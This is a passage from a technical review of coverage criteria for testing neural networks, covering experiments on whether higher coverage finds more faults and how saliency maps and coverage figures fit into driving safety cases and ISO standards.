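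The total number of combinations also depends on the autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, one autoencoder had 11 useful latent variables and another had 63. With 20 intervals per variable, the first has 1.3 million three-way combinations and the second has 318 million. A test set's coverage percentage therefore means little without details of the autoencoder used to compute it.

### Does it measure variety, and does it find faults?

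Each dSprites image has a known shape, size, rotation and position, so Dola and colleagues could use the dataset to check whether coverage responds to variety. They compared adding images with a new feature value to adding far more images without one. In one case, three-way coverage was 60.6% for images with two of the six sizes. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Adding the new value raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

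This is good evidence that the criterion measures variety in simple images, but the evidence on faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues sorted test images by their interval on one latent variable and built twenty test sets. The first set contained the images in the first interval, and each later set added the images in the next interval, until the twentieth contained all the images. Coverage and the number of misclassified images had a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1, both in classifiers of small images and in three ImageNet classifiers.

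A correlation this high was almost inevitable. Each set contains all the images of the previous one, so the numbers of covered combinations and misclassified images can't fall. If both rise at every step, the rank correlation is exactly 1, whatever the criterion measures. The number of images in each set would correlate with the errors in the same way. Kim and colleagues still repeat the claim of a strong correlation with fault detection in their 2026 review.

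Another experiment by Dola and colleagues provides a more informative comparison, although they intended it for a different purpose. They used mutation testing, which involves training deliberately faulty versions of a network and measuring the percentage that a test set exposes.

| Test set | Three-way coverage (%) | Faulty versions exposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits leaning left | 36.3 | 100 |
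| Digits leaning right | 32.8 | 93.3 |
| All digits | 59.3 | 100 |
| Footwear and bags | 25.2 | 91.9 |
| Clothing | 36.7 | 80.6 |
| All fashion images | 57.0 | 100 |

Dola and colleagues conclude that mutation testing is less sensitive to variety than their criterion. But their figures are also evidence against using the criterion to predict which faults a test set will expose. The test set of left-leaning digits exposed every faulty version, even though its coverage was far lower than the full set's. Clothing images had higher coverage than footwear and bags but exposed fewer faulty versions. Six test sets are too few to be conclusive, and the artificial faults may not resemble real ones.

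In a follow-up, *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) turn the criterion into a test generator. They choose combinations of latent values and generate an image for each. They can also restrict the search to rare inputs by choosing points in less likely parts of the latent space. They report more varied tests than earlier generators produced, and more success in targeting rare inputs that reveal faults. Dola's doctoral dissertation, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that the generated tests reach 100% coverage. That figure measures coverage of the generator's own latent space, which may not include everything that matters on a road.

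### Reading a latent variable

A tester can calculate t-way coverage without knowing what any latent variable means, but needs to know what the variables represent to describe a missing scene to a photographer. The usual way to find out is to encode an image, change one latent variable in small steps while keeping the others fixed, and decode each result back into an image.

For dSprites, the five useful latent variables seemed to control horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, while a sixth changed nothing visible. The latent variables were harder to interpret for real datasets. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues recognised tilt in the latent variables and used it to divide the test images into left-leaning and right-leaning digits, checking the result by hand. In their models of fashion images, the latent variables didn't correspond to features people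 could recognise, so they divided those images by type of object instead.

They also acknowledge that one latent variable can combine several features and that several latent variables can share one feature, so the problem of polysemantic neurons can return in the latent space. A name chosen from a latent variable's effect on one starting picture may also not fit its effect on another. For example, a variable that brightens the sky on an open road must do something else in a tunnel, where there is no sky.

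Saliency maps can show which part of a real picture affects a feature. For a latent variable, the tester computes the gradient of the encoder's output with respect to the pixels. For a feature in the Bayesian network, the gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients of the neurons' pre-activations. If a feature is 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, and brightening a pixel raises z₁ by 2 and z₂ by 1 per unit, the pixel's score for the feature is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. The tester can also run the same occlusion tests as for a single neuron, recording the feature's value instead of z.

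A saliency map shows which pixels are related to a latent variable, and redrawing the picture as the variable changes step by step shows how they change. For example, one latent variable might represent how far away a guardrail is, and another how brightly the sun lights it. Maps of both would highlight the rail, but the redrawn pictures would show it moving in the first case and brightening in the second. The decoder's drawings may be inaccurate, so the tester should also check that real pictures with high and low values of the variable differ in the expected way. Berthier and colleagues publish a cruder kind of map, which marks the pixels the solver changed to move a feature into a new interval.

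### Features of the network or features of the images

Bayesian-network coverage depends on what the tested network has learned, so if retraining changes the network, its features, intervals and coverage change too. This is useful for testing that network's behaviour. However, the criterion can't reveal a kind of scene if the chosen layers have discarded the information about it, as the Audi network seemed to do with traffic in adjacent lanes.

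A variational autoencoder might keep this information because it has to redraw the whole picture. But it would give the same coverage figure for a good driving network and for one that steers at random. Redrawing a picture accurately also depends mostly on large areas such as road and sky, so a distant pedestrian may have little effect on the latent variables. In the ImageNet experiment, the classifiers received pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but Dola and colleagues shrank them to 32 by 32 before training the autoencoder, and a pedestrian could disappear entirely at that size.

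The detector that rejects unfamiliar images poses a further risk to safety testing. It prevents meaningless pictures from raising coverage, but it can also exclude unusual conditions that a car will eventually meet. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, it rejected most digit and fashion images whose brightness a test generator had changed. Yet the steering error in *DeepXplore* occurred on a darkened copy of an ordinary frame. Testers using such a detector would need to examine the rejected images separately instead of discarding them.

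Unlike latent-feature coverage, Bayesian-network coverage has open intervals that count values beyond the training range. It is therefore better at registering unusual behaviour, but it has no comparable check that an image is realistic. Using both criteria would address some of these gaps. Images that fill new latent combinations but no new network features may show differences that the network ignores, and a tester could check whether it should.

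The t-way count would also work with named concepts or with features from a sparse autoencoder, because it requires only a list of features and their states. The length of that list would be a serious obstacle, since an autoencoder with 2,048 features has 2,096,128 pairs. If a picture activates 30 features, both features are active in only 435 pairs, or 0.02% of the total. Many of the remaining pairs may be impossible in a real scene, as with pairs of neuron states.

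## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more faults

A tester who adds pictures to raise coverage expects them to reveal more wrong outputs than the same number of pictures chosen another way. Most experiments that test this expectation use neuron coverage, the simplest coverage measure. Pei and colleagues, who proposed the measure, ran the first of them.

### The evidence in favour

Pei and colleagues showed that ordinary test sets leave some neurons uncovered. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three digit classifiers, while ten random digits covered between 26% and 33%. Testers could therefore try to cover the remaining neurons, although a neuron that 10,000 digits never activate strongly may have no part in recognising digits.

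They also compared pairs of images in LeNet-5, a classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. A pair of different digits therefore covered about 121 neurons in total, compared with 94 for a pair of the same digit, so coverage does reflect a difference relevant to the network's task. But a tester could also see from the labels which digits a test set contains.

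A more direct test used their image generator. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until one network disagrees with the others, which means at least one is wrong. It can also try to raise neuron coverage at the same time. The table shows three runs on 2,000 MNIST images, first without and then with the coverage goal.

| Run | Neuron coverage (%) | Average distance from the original image | Disagreements found |
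|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4 → 70.6 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7 → 67.8 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9 → 70.2 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The generator found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements with the coverage goal than without it. Pei and colleagues argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. They say the coverage goal makes the failures more diverse. This is a reasonable defence, but they didn't count how many different causes the failures had. They measured diversity by adding up the pixel differences between each new image and its original, so ten images with the same large change would score as highly diverse. In this experiment, the generator could only brighten or darken a whole image, so the higher diversity score may mean little more than a stronger change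 in lighting.

Retraining on the generated images improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images. But the generator had searched for disagreements as well as coverage, so this doesn't show that coverage caused the improvement.

### Attacks that also raise coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised coverage and recorded what happened to the tests. They started with two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), which look for a small change to an image that makes the network wrong. They then gave each attack an additional penalty to keep low:

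penalty = λ × Σ over layers of D(activity in the layer, evenly spread activity)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a layer of four neurons, D is 0.69 if two neurons share all the activity equally and 0 if all four do. Lowering the penalty therefore tends to activate previously inactive neurons. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

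The experiments used eight networks, including two DAVE-2 steering networks, and 2,095 test sets. Each set had 100 images, so differences in test set size can't explain the results. With a threshold of 0.2, the method raised coverage by an average of 17% of its original value. With a threshold of 0.75, coverage fell slightly on average for one steering network and by 16% for the other.

Without the penalty, the attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images. The success rate fell with each increase in λ, reaching 35% at the highest weight. For the steering networks, an attack counted as successful if it moved the angle into a different two-degree interval.

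Harel-Canada and colleagues then measured the correlation between coverage and attack success for every combination of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), while 33 were negative. Averaged across networks, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight pairings of attack and threshold. For ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 classifier, five of the eight correlations were above 0.5. For one DAVE-2 network under the PGD attack, the correlation was 0.30 with a threshold of 0 and −0.45 with a threshold of 0.5. The relation seems more inconsistent than harmful, although the researchers conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. They also write that they found a lack of correlation and do not consider neuron coverage useless.

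The fall in attack success from 65% to 35% may also have little to do with coverage. Adding a second goal to an attack creates a trade-off, so a heavy penalty for something irrelevant, such as the image's average colour, would probably reduce success too. Comparing the coverage penalty with an irrelevant one would help to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of adding any second goal.

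The results for naturalness were more clearly negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two automatic scores, one of which compares the features an ImageNet classifier computes for the altered and original images. Higher coverage correlated with less natural images in 44 of 64 cases, and only one case had a strong correlation in the other direction. This matters because testers waste time checking images that no camera would record.

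They also measured output impartiality, which is how evenly predictions are spread across classes. It correlated negatively with coverage in 21 of 64 cases and strongly positively in 3. They explain that images of some classes activate more neurons to begin with, so an attack that raises coverage tends to push the model's predictions towards those classes.

### Coverage, robustness and retraining

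A robust network keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one on adversarial examples from three attacks, which gave 100 networks in total. They used eight criteria to measure how much of each network the original test images covered, and compared the results with measures of robustness. One of these measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer.

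The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.29 and −0.16. If there were no ties, the network with higher coverage was the more robust one in only 36% to 42% of pairs of networks. Across all eight criteria, the only positive correlation was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for a criterion that counts neurons activated more strongly than in training.

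This experiment changes the network and keeps the test images the same, but a tester usually has one network and must choose the images. Coverage can also vary a lot between networks for reasons unrelated to the tests. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports neuron coverage of 42% for a 19-layer VGG network and 75% for a 21-layer ResNet, measured on CIFAR-10 test images with a threshold of 0.75. The negative correlation found by Dong and colleagues therefore doesn't imply that a test set with higher coverage finds fewer faults in a given network.

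Their retraining results are more relevant. They calculated how much adding the adversarial examples to the original test set increased coverage, and how much retraining on examples from the same attack improved the network's robustness. Greater gains in coverage were not associated with greater gains in robustness for any criterion.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) examined retraining more closely in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They repeated a study by Yan and colleagues on more networks and added an experiment with the following steps.

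1. Split the training images into several parts.
2. Alter the images in one part, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them.
3. Keep an altered image if the network gets it wrong and it raises coverage.
4. Add the images that were kept to the training set, retrain the network and measure its quality.
5. Repeat with the next part, using the retrained network.

For comparison, they ran the same procedure but kept only wrongly classified images that did not raise coverage. If errors that raise coverage are more useful, the first procedure should produce better networks. They found no significant difference on any of 11 measures, most of which describe how easily attacks fool the network or how much an attack must alter an image to succeed. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the procedures were equally good, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487.

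This comparison isolates coverage better than the others because both procedures keep only images the network gets wrong. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there is none. Two of the p-values were 0.079, so a larger experiment might find a small effect.

Yang and colleagues also found that gradient-based attacks caused significantly more errors than DeepHunter, a tool that alters images and uses coverage to guide its search. This is expected, since the attacks search for errors directly. However, training networks to resist the attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, even when DeepHunter could only make changes such as adjusting brightness or adding noise. Coverage-guided tests can therefore expose failures that the attacks miss, which gives some support to the argument that tests shouldn't be judged only by the number of errors they find. But the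 difference may be due to the types of image change rather than to coverage.

### What a coverage criterion has to do

Thresholds also discard information. With a threshold of 0.75, activations of 0.76 and 5 count as the same thing. NeuraL Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neuron outputs spread and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons:

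NeuraL Coverage of the layer = (sum of the absolute values of all covariances) / m²

The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The figure for the whole network is the sum of the figures for its layers.

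In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues apply the three requirements mentioned in connection with Bayesian-network coverage. Coverage must not fall when a tester adds tests, must not depend on their order, and must have a known maximum. NeuraL Coverage can fall as testers add tests, and it has no maximum they could use to decide when to stop.

Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, although the first two tests still exercise everything they did before.

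Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the value only when it rises, but then the final value depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 10 and −10 come first, the value reaches 100 and the tests with 5 and −5 have no effect. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5 after all four.

To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A tester comparing two test sets could easily mistake a gap this large for a difference in quality. In every network, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score hardly reflects the other layers.

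NeuraL Coverage is also unsuitable for counting feature combinations, even though it considers pairs of neurons. Suppose two neurons both output 10 in one test and −10 in another. Every entry in their covariance matrix is 100, so the layer scores 100. Two more tests add the missing combinations, (10, −10) and (−10, 10). The covariance between the neurons is now zero, and the score falls to 50. Coverage in the pair table from fortiss and DENSO, with positive outputs counted as "on", would rise from 50% to 100%. Kim and colleagues make a related criticism, using two sets of three neurons that are correlated in quite different ways but get the same score.

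According to Kim and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues argued that coverage of neural networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should simply make the value as high as possible. The critics accept that NeuraL Coverage could guide a test generator in this way, and they consider the original experiment on guiding a generator well designed. They also agree that thresholds lose information, but they object that developers can't use the score to tell how complete their testing is.

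A criterion can meet these requirements and still fail to find faults. Neuron coverage meets all three but performed poorly in the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues.

### Adversarial examples, varied inputs and real faults

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure success differently. Harel-Canada and colleagues mainly counted adversarial examples, which are easy to produce. Their attacks fooled the networks on 65% of images without using coverage, so finding another adversarial example reveals little about where a network is likely to fail. The carefully chosen pixel changes in these examples are also unlikely to occur by chance on a road, although they matter if someone might attack the car.

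According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, nine studies added error-revealing inputs to a test set and measured the change in coverage. Only five used the fairer design of Xie and colleagues, who replaced existing inputs so that the test set stayed the same size.

Other studies judge a coverage criterion by whether it gives more diverse test sets higher coverage. Yuan and colleagues compared a full test set of 10,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies of only 100 images. They assumed that the full set was more diverse and that a good criterion must therefore give it higher coverage. Kim and colleagues object to both assumptions. Two noisy copies may look the same to a person but affect the neurons quite differently, so their diversity depends on how one measures it. A diverse test set can also have low coverage. For example, a set of only strange road scenes could be very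 diverse but leave ordinary driving untested. The same objection applies to the papers on DeepImportance and latent-feature coverage, which also counted it in their criteria's favour that coverage rose with diversity.

An example from the critics shows how much the choice of measure matters. Kim and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test set into 40 clusters and selected one image from each. If diversity is measured only by the number of clusters reached, these 40 images are as diverse as all 10,000. Few testers would be satisfied with 40 images, so this kind of diversity isn't enough either.

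Real faults include ordinary photographs that a network misclassifies and developers' mistakes in its code or training. Testers most want to find these faults, but studies of coverage have mostly used adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage criteria on real faults but note that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists. As a substitute, they made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network with a tool that imitates developers' mistakes.

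The original test images exposed 44 of the faulty versions, while images that an attack had altered without changing the network's answer exposed 46. This is a counterexample to Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the original images must be better at revealing faults, but a difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better.

### Newer comparisons

The most recent comparison is more favourable to coverage-guided testing. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) added effects such as fog, rain and motion blur to correctly classified images, using coverage to guide the search for failures. They tested all 84 combinations of seven coverage criteria, three methods of choosing the next image to alter, and four datasets, one of which consists of photographs of German traffic signs.

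Retraining on the images that caused errors raised accuracy on other altered images by an average of 77.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.4 points. This is strong evidence that the generated images help make networks resistant to the same types of change. But all 84 configurations used coverage to guide the search, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain random alterations would have produced.

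Very different criteria led to similar gains in accuracy, so the image changes themselves may be responsible for most of the benefit. Running times varied much more. Latent Space Class Dispersion, which summarises a late layer by the centre of each class, took an average of 128 minutes. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and a version that divides each neuron's range into many sections took more than two days.

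Vekariya and colleagues describe criteria that count the activations of single neurons and criteria that compare late-layer activations with those seen in training. Their main findings don't include results for Importance-Driven Coverage or Neuron Path Coverage. Xie and colleagues tested Importance-Driven Coverage as a competitor to their own criterion, so their result is only partly independent. The 2026 review by Kim and colleagues describes Neuron Path Coverage but doesn't compare how many faults it finds.

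### From single neurons to feature combinations

The experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only counts of single neurons, so they don't show whether combinations would do better. Dong and colleagues came closer with a criterion that records the most active neurons in every layer and treats the complete list as one pattern. It had no positive correlation with robustness. However, almost every image may produce a different list in a deep network, and the criterion would then do little more than count images. A table of neuron pairs might behave differently.

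Pair coverage is more demanding than single-neuron coverage, because a test set that produces every possible on-off state for every pair of neurons must also activate every neuron that any image can activate. Kim and colleagues call this relation subsumption and point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that the more demanding criterion finds more faults. A tester may have to spend money on pictures of additional combinations that the network already handles well.

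The finding about biased predictions may not apply to pair coverage. Neuron coverage favours certain classes because an image that activates many neurons contributes more than one that activates few. But every image fills the same share of a pair table. A search for missing pairs would instead favour images with unusual patterns of activity, which could still come mostly from a few classes.

The finding about unnatural images probably does apply, because a search for missing pairs can also produce images that no camera would record. A tester who uses only real photographs avoids this problem but may never find some of the missing pairs.

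Pair coverage and Importance-Driven Coverage also meet the three requirements for a coverage criterion, but some combinations are impossible, which makes maximum coverage less useful as a signal to stop testing.

Of the 89 studies in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, 64 used MNIST and only 9 used the Udacity driving data. MNIST contains only handwritten digits, with no weather, shadows or traffic, so results on it can't show whether a driving test set needs pictures of a pedestrian on a wet road in glare.

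A useful experiment would take one driving network and split a fixed budget for labelling real road pictures between pictures that fill missing feature combinations, random pictures, and pictures where the network is least certain. The researchers would then count how many different situations with wrong steering each group revealed. Including the uncertain pictures is important because, according to the survey, coverage has often been less effective than uncertainty for choosing which images to label.

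## Saliency maps and coverage figures in a driving safety case

A carmaker uses tests to find faults in a self-driving car, but before selling it, the company also has to argue that the faults it hasn't found pose an acceptable risk. Engineers set out this argument in a safety case, which divides a claim about the system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) sketches an example, though not a complete one, for a convolutional network that detects objects in camera images so that the car can avoid hitting them.

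### The claim, its parts and the evidence

The main claim is that the remaining risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable. A network has a functional insufficiency when it runs as its developers built it but isn't good enough, for example because it misses a person in fog. A separate argument covers hardware failures and ordinary programming errors.

To make the claim testable, Burton and colleagues suggest a requirement that sets four numbers: the distance from which the detector must locate people, its sideways accuracy, and its limits for missed people and false alarms. The right numbers depend on the rest of the car, since the detector can be allowed to miss more people if radar reliably finds them. The safety case must therefore also state its assumptions, such as how often each kind of object occurs and whether the camera can resolve a person 100 metres away.

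Five sub-claims support the main claim, each concerning a possible cause of insufficiency.

| Sub-claim | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The developers have defined the environment well, and the training data reflects it | Children running into the road are too rare in the data |
| The detector copes when the environment changes | Pedestrians and vehicles look different a few years later |
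| The detector behaves uniformly within critical classes of situations | A change too small for people to notice hides a pedestrian |
| The detector copes with differences between the training computer and the car's computer | The car filters its images differently |
| The detector copes with changes to the rest of the car | A new model has its camera at a different height |

Burton and colleagues propose five kinds of evidence: coverage of the training data, explanations of what the network has learned, estimates of its uncertainty, tests of its outputs alone, and checks while the car is driving. They expect each sub-claim to need more than one kind. The checks during driving can, for instance, test whether a pedestrian detected in one frame also appears in the next, as it normally should, or compare the detection with radar.

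### What saliency maps add to the case

Saliency maps are one proposed way to explain what the network has learned. An engineer can use them to check whether the detector relies on plausible parts of the picture, and to help find the cause when a test fails. One possible cause is data leakage, which here means that the network has learned from a hidden correlation in the training pictures. For example, if most of the training pictures with pedestrians came from a camera with a scratched lens, a map that highlights the scratch would suggest that the network uses the scratch to detect pedestrians.

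Saliency maps are safer for diagnosing failed tests than for plausibility checks. In diagnosis, the map only points to a possible cause, such as a scratch in the picture, and the engineer can remove it and run the test again. A misleading map then wastes time but doesn't make the car seem safer. In a plausibility check, the map itself is the evidence, and a sensible-looking map can be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps barely changed when they replaced the trained weights with random ones.

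A manual check also covers too few pictures to establish that a failure is rare. Suppose the detector relies on a wrong cue in one picture out of 1,000, and an engineer examines 300 randomly chosen maps. The chance that at least one shows the problem is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

Missed pedestrians are harder to explain than detected ones. If the detector reports nothing, the engineer has to start from the low "pedestrian" score at the right place in the picture and look for regions that lowered it. A saliency method that leaves such regions out of its map would therefore be a poor choice. Burton and colleagues describe maps of the regions that most influence the result, but don't distinguish between those that raise a score and those that lower it.

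They are much more tentative about coverage of the network itself. They write that code coverage gives no relevant insight into a function that consists of large grids of numbers. They think someone could conceivably find a useful measure of how well tests cover the network's computations, but they propose no criterion or target. Their plans for covering scenes are more definite. They want the training data to include known critical situations, such as particular combinations of weather and traffic, and they want to use statistical methods to reduce the number of unknown ones.

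### Why code coverage works and neuron coverage doesn't

In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) explain why a coverage figure for a network can't serve the same purpose as code coverage. They worked at Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, but their presentation doesn't represent the ministry's views.

Testers of ordinary software derive their tests from the requirements, as Hayhurst and colleagues recommend. If every test passes but some code never runs, then the requirements omit something the software rightly does, the software does something unnecessary, or the tests are incomplete. Engineers can read that code to find out which. If the tests pass and run all the code, engineers have some confidence that the requirements describe everything the software does, though the software may still contain errors.

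According to Ashmore and Banks, this reasoning depends on four conditions, none of which holds for neural networks.

1. The requirements are complete. They must also be accurate, unambiguous and possible to verify. Developers use networks for open problems such as recognising a person, for which nobody can write such a list. In an earlier paper, Banks and Ashmore, in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that the training data captures the requirements. This gives engineers something to examine, but if the data contains no wheelchair users, tests drawn from the same source won't reveal the omission.
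2. Engineers can divide the requirements into parts small enough to program and test. The results for the parts then support a conclusion about the whole. An engineer can divide "avoid pedestrians" into detection distances and error rates, but can't continue until there is a requirement for each weight.
3. Behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code. In the braking program from the introduction, one line decides whether an obstacle or a red light makes the car brake. The link between a neuron's activation and the car's behaviour is indirect, and researchers don't understand it well.
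4. Testers can measure coverage efficiently. Highly optimised chips may not make the activations of individual neurons readily available. Testers could measure them on a development computer instead, but they would then have to show that the car's chip produces the same activations.

The evidence for these four verdicts isn't equally strong. Ashmore and Banks accept that some division of the requirements may be possible, and a chip that reports its activations would remove the measurement problem. The lack of complete requirements and the weak link between neurons and behaviour are more fundamental problems, and they prevent a tester from interpreting a gap in coverage. An on-off pattern that never occurs might indicate a missing requirement, an unwanted feature, a missing test or a scene that can't exist.

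### Five other uses for coverage

Ashmore and Banks still consider coverage useful for other purposes:

- deciding whether it is worth collecting more training data
- comparing the training data with independent verification data according to how the network responds to each
- generating inputs that usefully extend the training data
- choosing the better-covered of two networks that perform about equally well
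- monitoring the network in operation by comparing its activation patterns with recorded ones

Coverage is useful for comparing datasets because the comparison doesn't require names for the neurons or a meaningful maximum coverage figure. Suppose the training pictures fill 9,000 cells in a table of neuron pairs, and the verification pictures fill 6,000 of the same cells and 50 new ones. An engineer can look at the pictures that filled the 50 new cells, since they produced combinations that never occurred in training. The engineer can also look at the training pictures that filled the 3,000 cells the verification pictures missed, to check whether the verification set lacks a kind of scene.

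Choosing between networks by their coverage is harder to justify, because Dong and colleagues found that networks with higher coverage were mostly no more robust. Monitoring a network while the car is driving is more promising, but it requires the car's chip to output the network's activations, which Ashmore and Banks themselves say may be difficult.

### Whether naming neurons meets the conditions

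Labelling neurons by what they respond to would help most in linking a network's structure to its behaviour. If a neuron reliably responds to pedestrians and no test activates it, the tester knows to add pictures of pedestrians, but would still have to measure how the neuron affects the output.

Neuron names can't make the requirements complete, but they can reveal features that no requirement justifies, such as the palm-tree neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found to be relevant for "ox". They also divide the task only after training, into parts that engineers didn't choose. If no neuron matches "pedestrian at night", the network may not have learned that feature, or may have spread it over many neurons. Names also add work to measurement, because engineers have to recheck them whenever they retrain the network.

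Work on traceability supports this mixed answer. In ordinary software, a trace links a piece of code to the requirement that justifies it, often through a comment with the requirement's number. Untraced code may be unnecessary or harmful, and an untraced requirement may never have been implemented. In 2017, the fortiss group proposed neuron-to-feature traceability, which would apply the same idea to neurons.

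Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, decided against tracing at this level, although they also worked at fortiss and Diehl had co-written the earlier proposal. They considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software could create such links automatically, but they thought a reviewer would learn nothing from them because nobody could yet interpret a particular neuron's role.

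That now looks too pessimistic for some neurons, such as the airplane neuron that Bau and colleagues studied. But traceability requires a justification for every part, and many neurons have no clear description. A reviewer who relies on neuron names could also wrongly conclude that a problem is gone. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the neurons named for reddened skin and other artefacts, their melanoma detector remained sensitive to a red tint.

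Aravantinos and Diehl also raise an objection that would remain even with better names. If engineers could divide "recognise pedestrians" into requirements precise enough to program, they could write the program themselves and wouldn't need a network. They therefore replace the detailed requirements with the training data, architecture and training settings that determine the trained network.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose justifying the training data with a domain coverage model. Engineers divide the car's environment into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each training picture to a part and each part to a requirement. A part with too many pictures is too broad to justify any of them individually, while one with hardly any is probably too narrow to cover. To justify the network's design, engineers would link every version to the previous one and to a measured improvement.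 Aravantinos and Diehl concede that a developer could cheat by presenting the final version as the first attempt.

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and the two researchers published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. This is a fair criticism, because the links show only what the developers gave the network, not what it learned. Named neurons could supplement the links. If pictures labelled "roundabout" produce similar activations to those labelled "straight road", an engineer has a reason to test roundabouts more closely.

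### What the standards require

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity. A method that appears only in a list or a guideline is optional.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is the main document for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full International Standard. It applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles and doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It includes sections on categories of evidence and on methods for testing AI components. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

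*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. Developers must trace their dataset requirements to safety requirements and give every test a pass criterion. They must derive tests by a suitable combination of methods, such as analysing the requirements, grouping similar inputs and testing boundary values. None of the listed requirements mentions saliency maps or neuron coverage. A company can offer either as evidence, but it has to make its own case for the value of that evidence.

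ISO 21448 covers the functional insufficiencies that concern Burton and colleagues. Its 2021 draft required numerical acceptance criteria for the hazards. According to Sahu and Carlan's *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024), the 2022 standard requires datasets that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. A company might use neuron coverage to look for gaps in its data, but high coverage wouldn't establish that the data resembles real roads, because unrealistic images can raise coverage too.

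ISO/IEC (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, lists neuron coverage along with threshold coverage, sign-change coverage and several other measures. The report is titled "Guidelines", so testers may use these measures but don't have to. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC (2025), gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems. A catalogue summary of the ISO/IEC draft includes explainability assessments among the evaluation methods, but the guidance does not require saliency maps.

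A report on the website of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a chapter that defines explainability and surveys methods for achieving it. The survey can help a manufacturer choose a method, but it doesn't make saliency maps a requirement for certifying an aircraft.

### Recent safety arguments

Published driving safety cases from 2025 and 2026 that use saliency maps or neuron coverage are hard to find. The detailed example in Hawkins's guide, about a network that detects stop signs, takes a different approach. It illustrates how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 rather than describing a car in use.

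One of its requirements is that the network detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Hawkins combines this with limits on false detections and position errors in a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The network must reach this score across a range of conditions:

- rain, fog and glare angle, with four levels each
- ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to the sign, with three levels each

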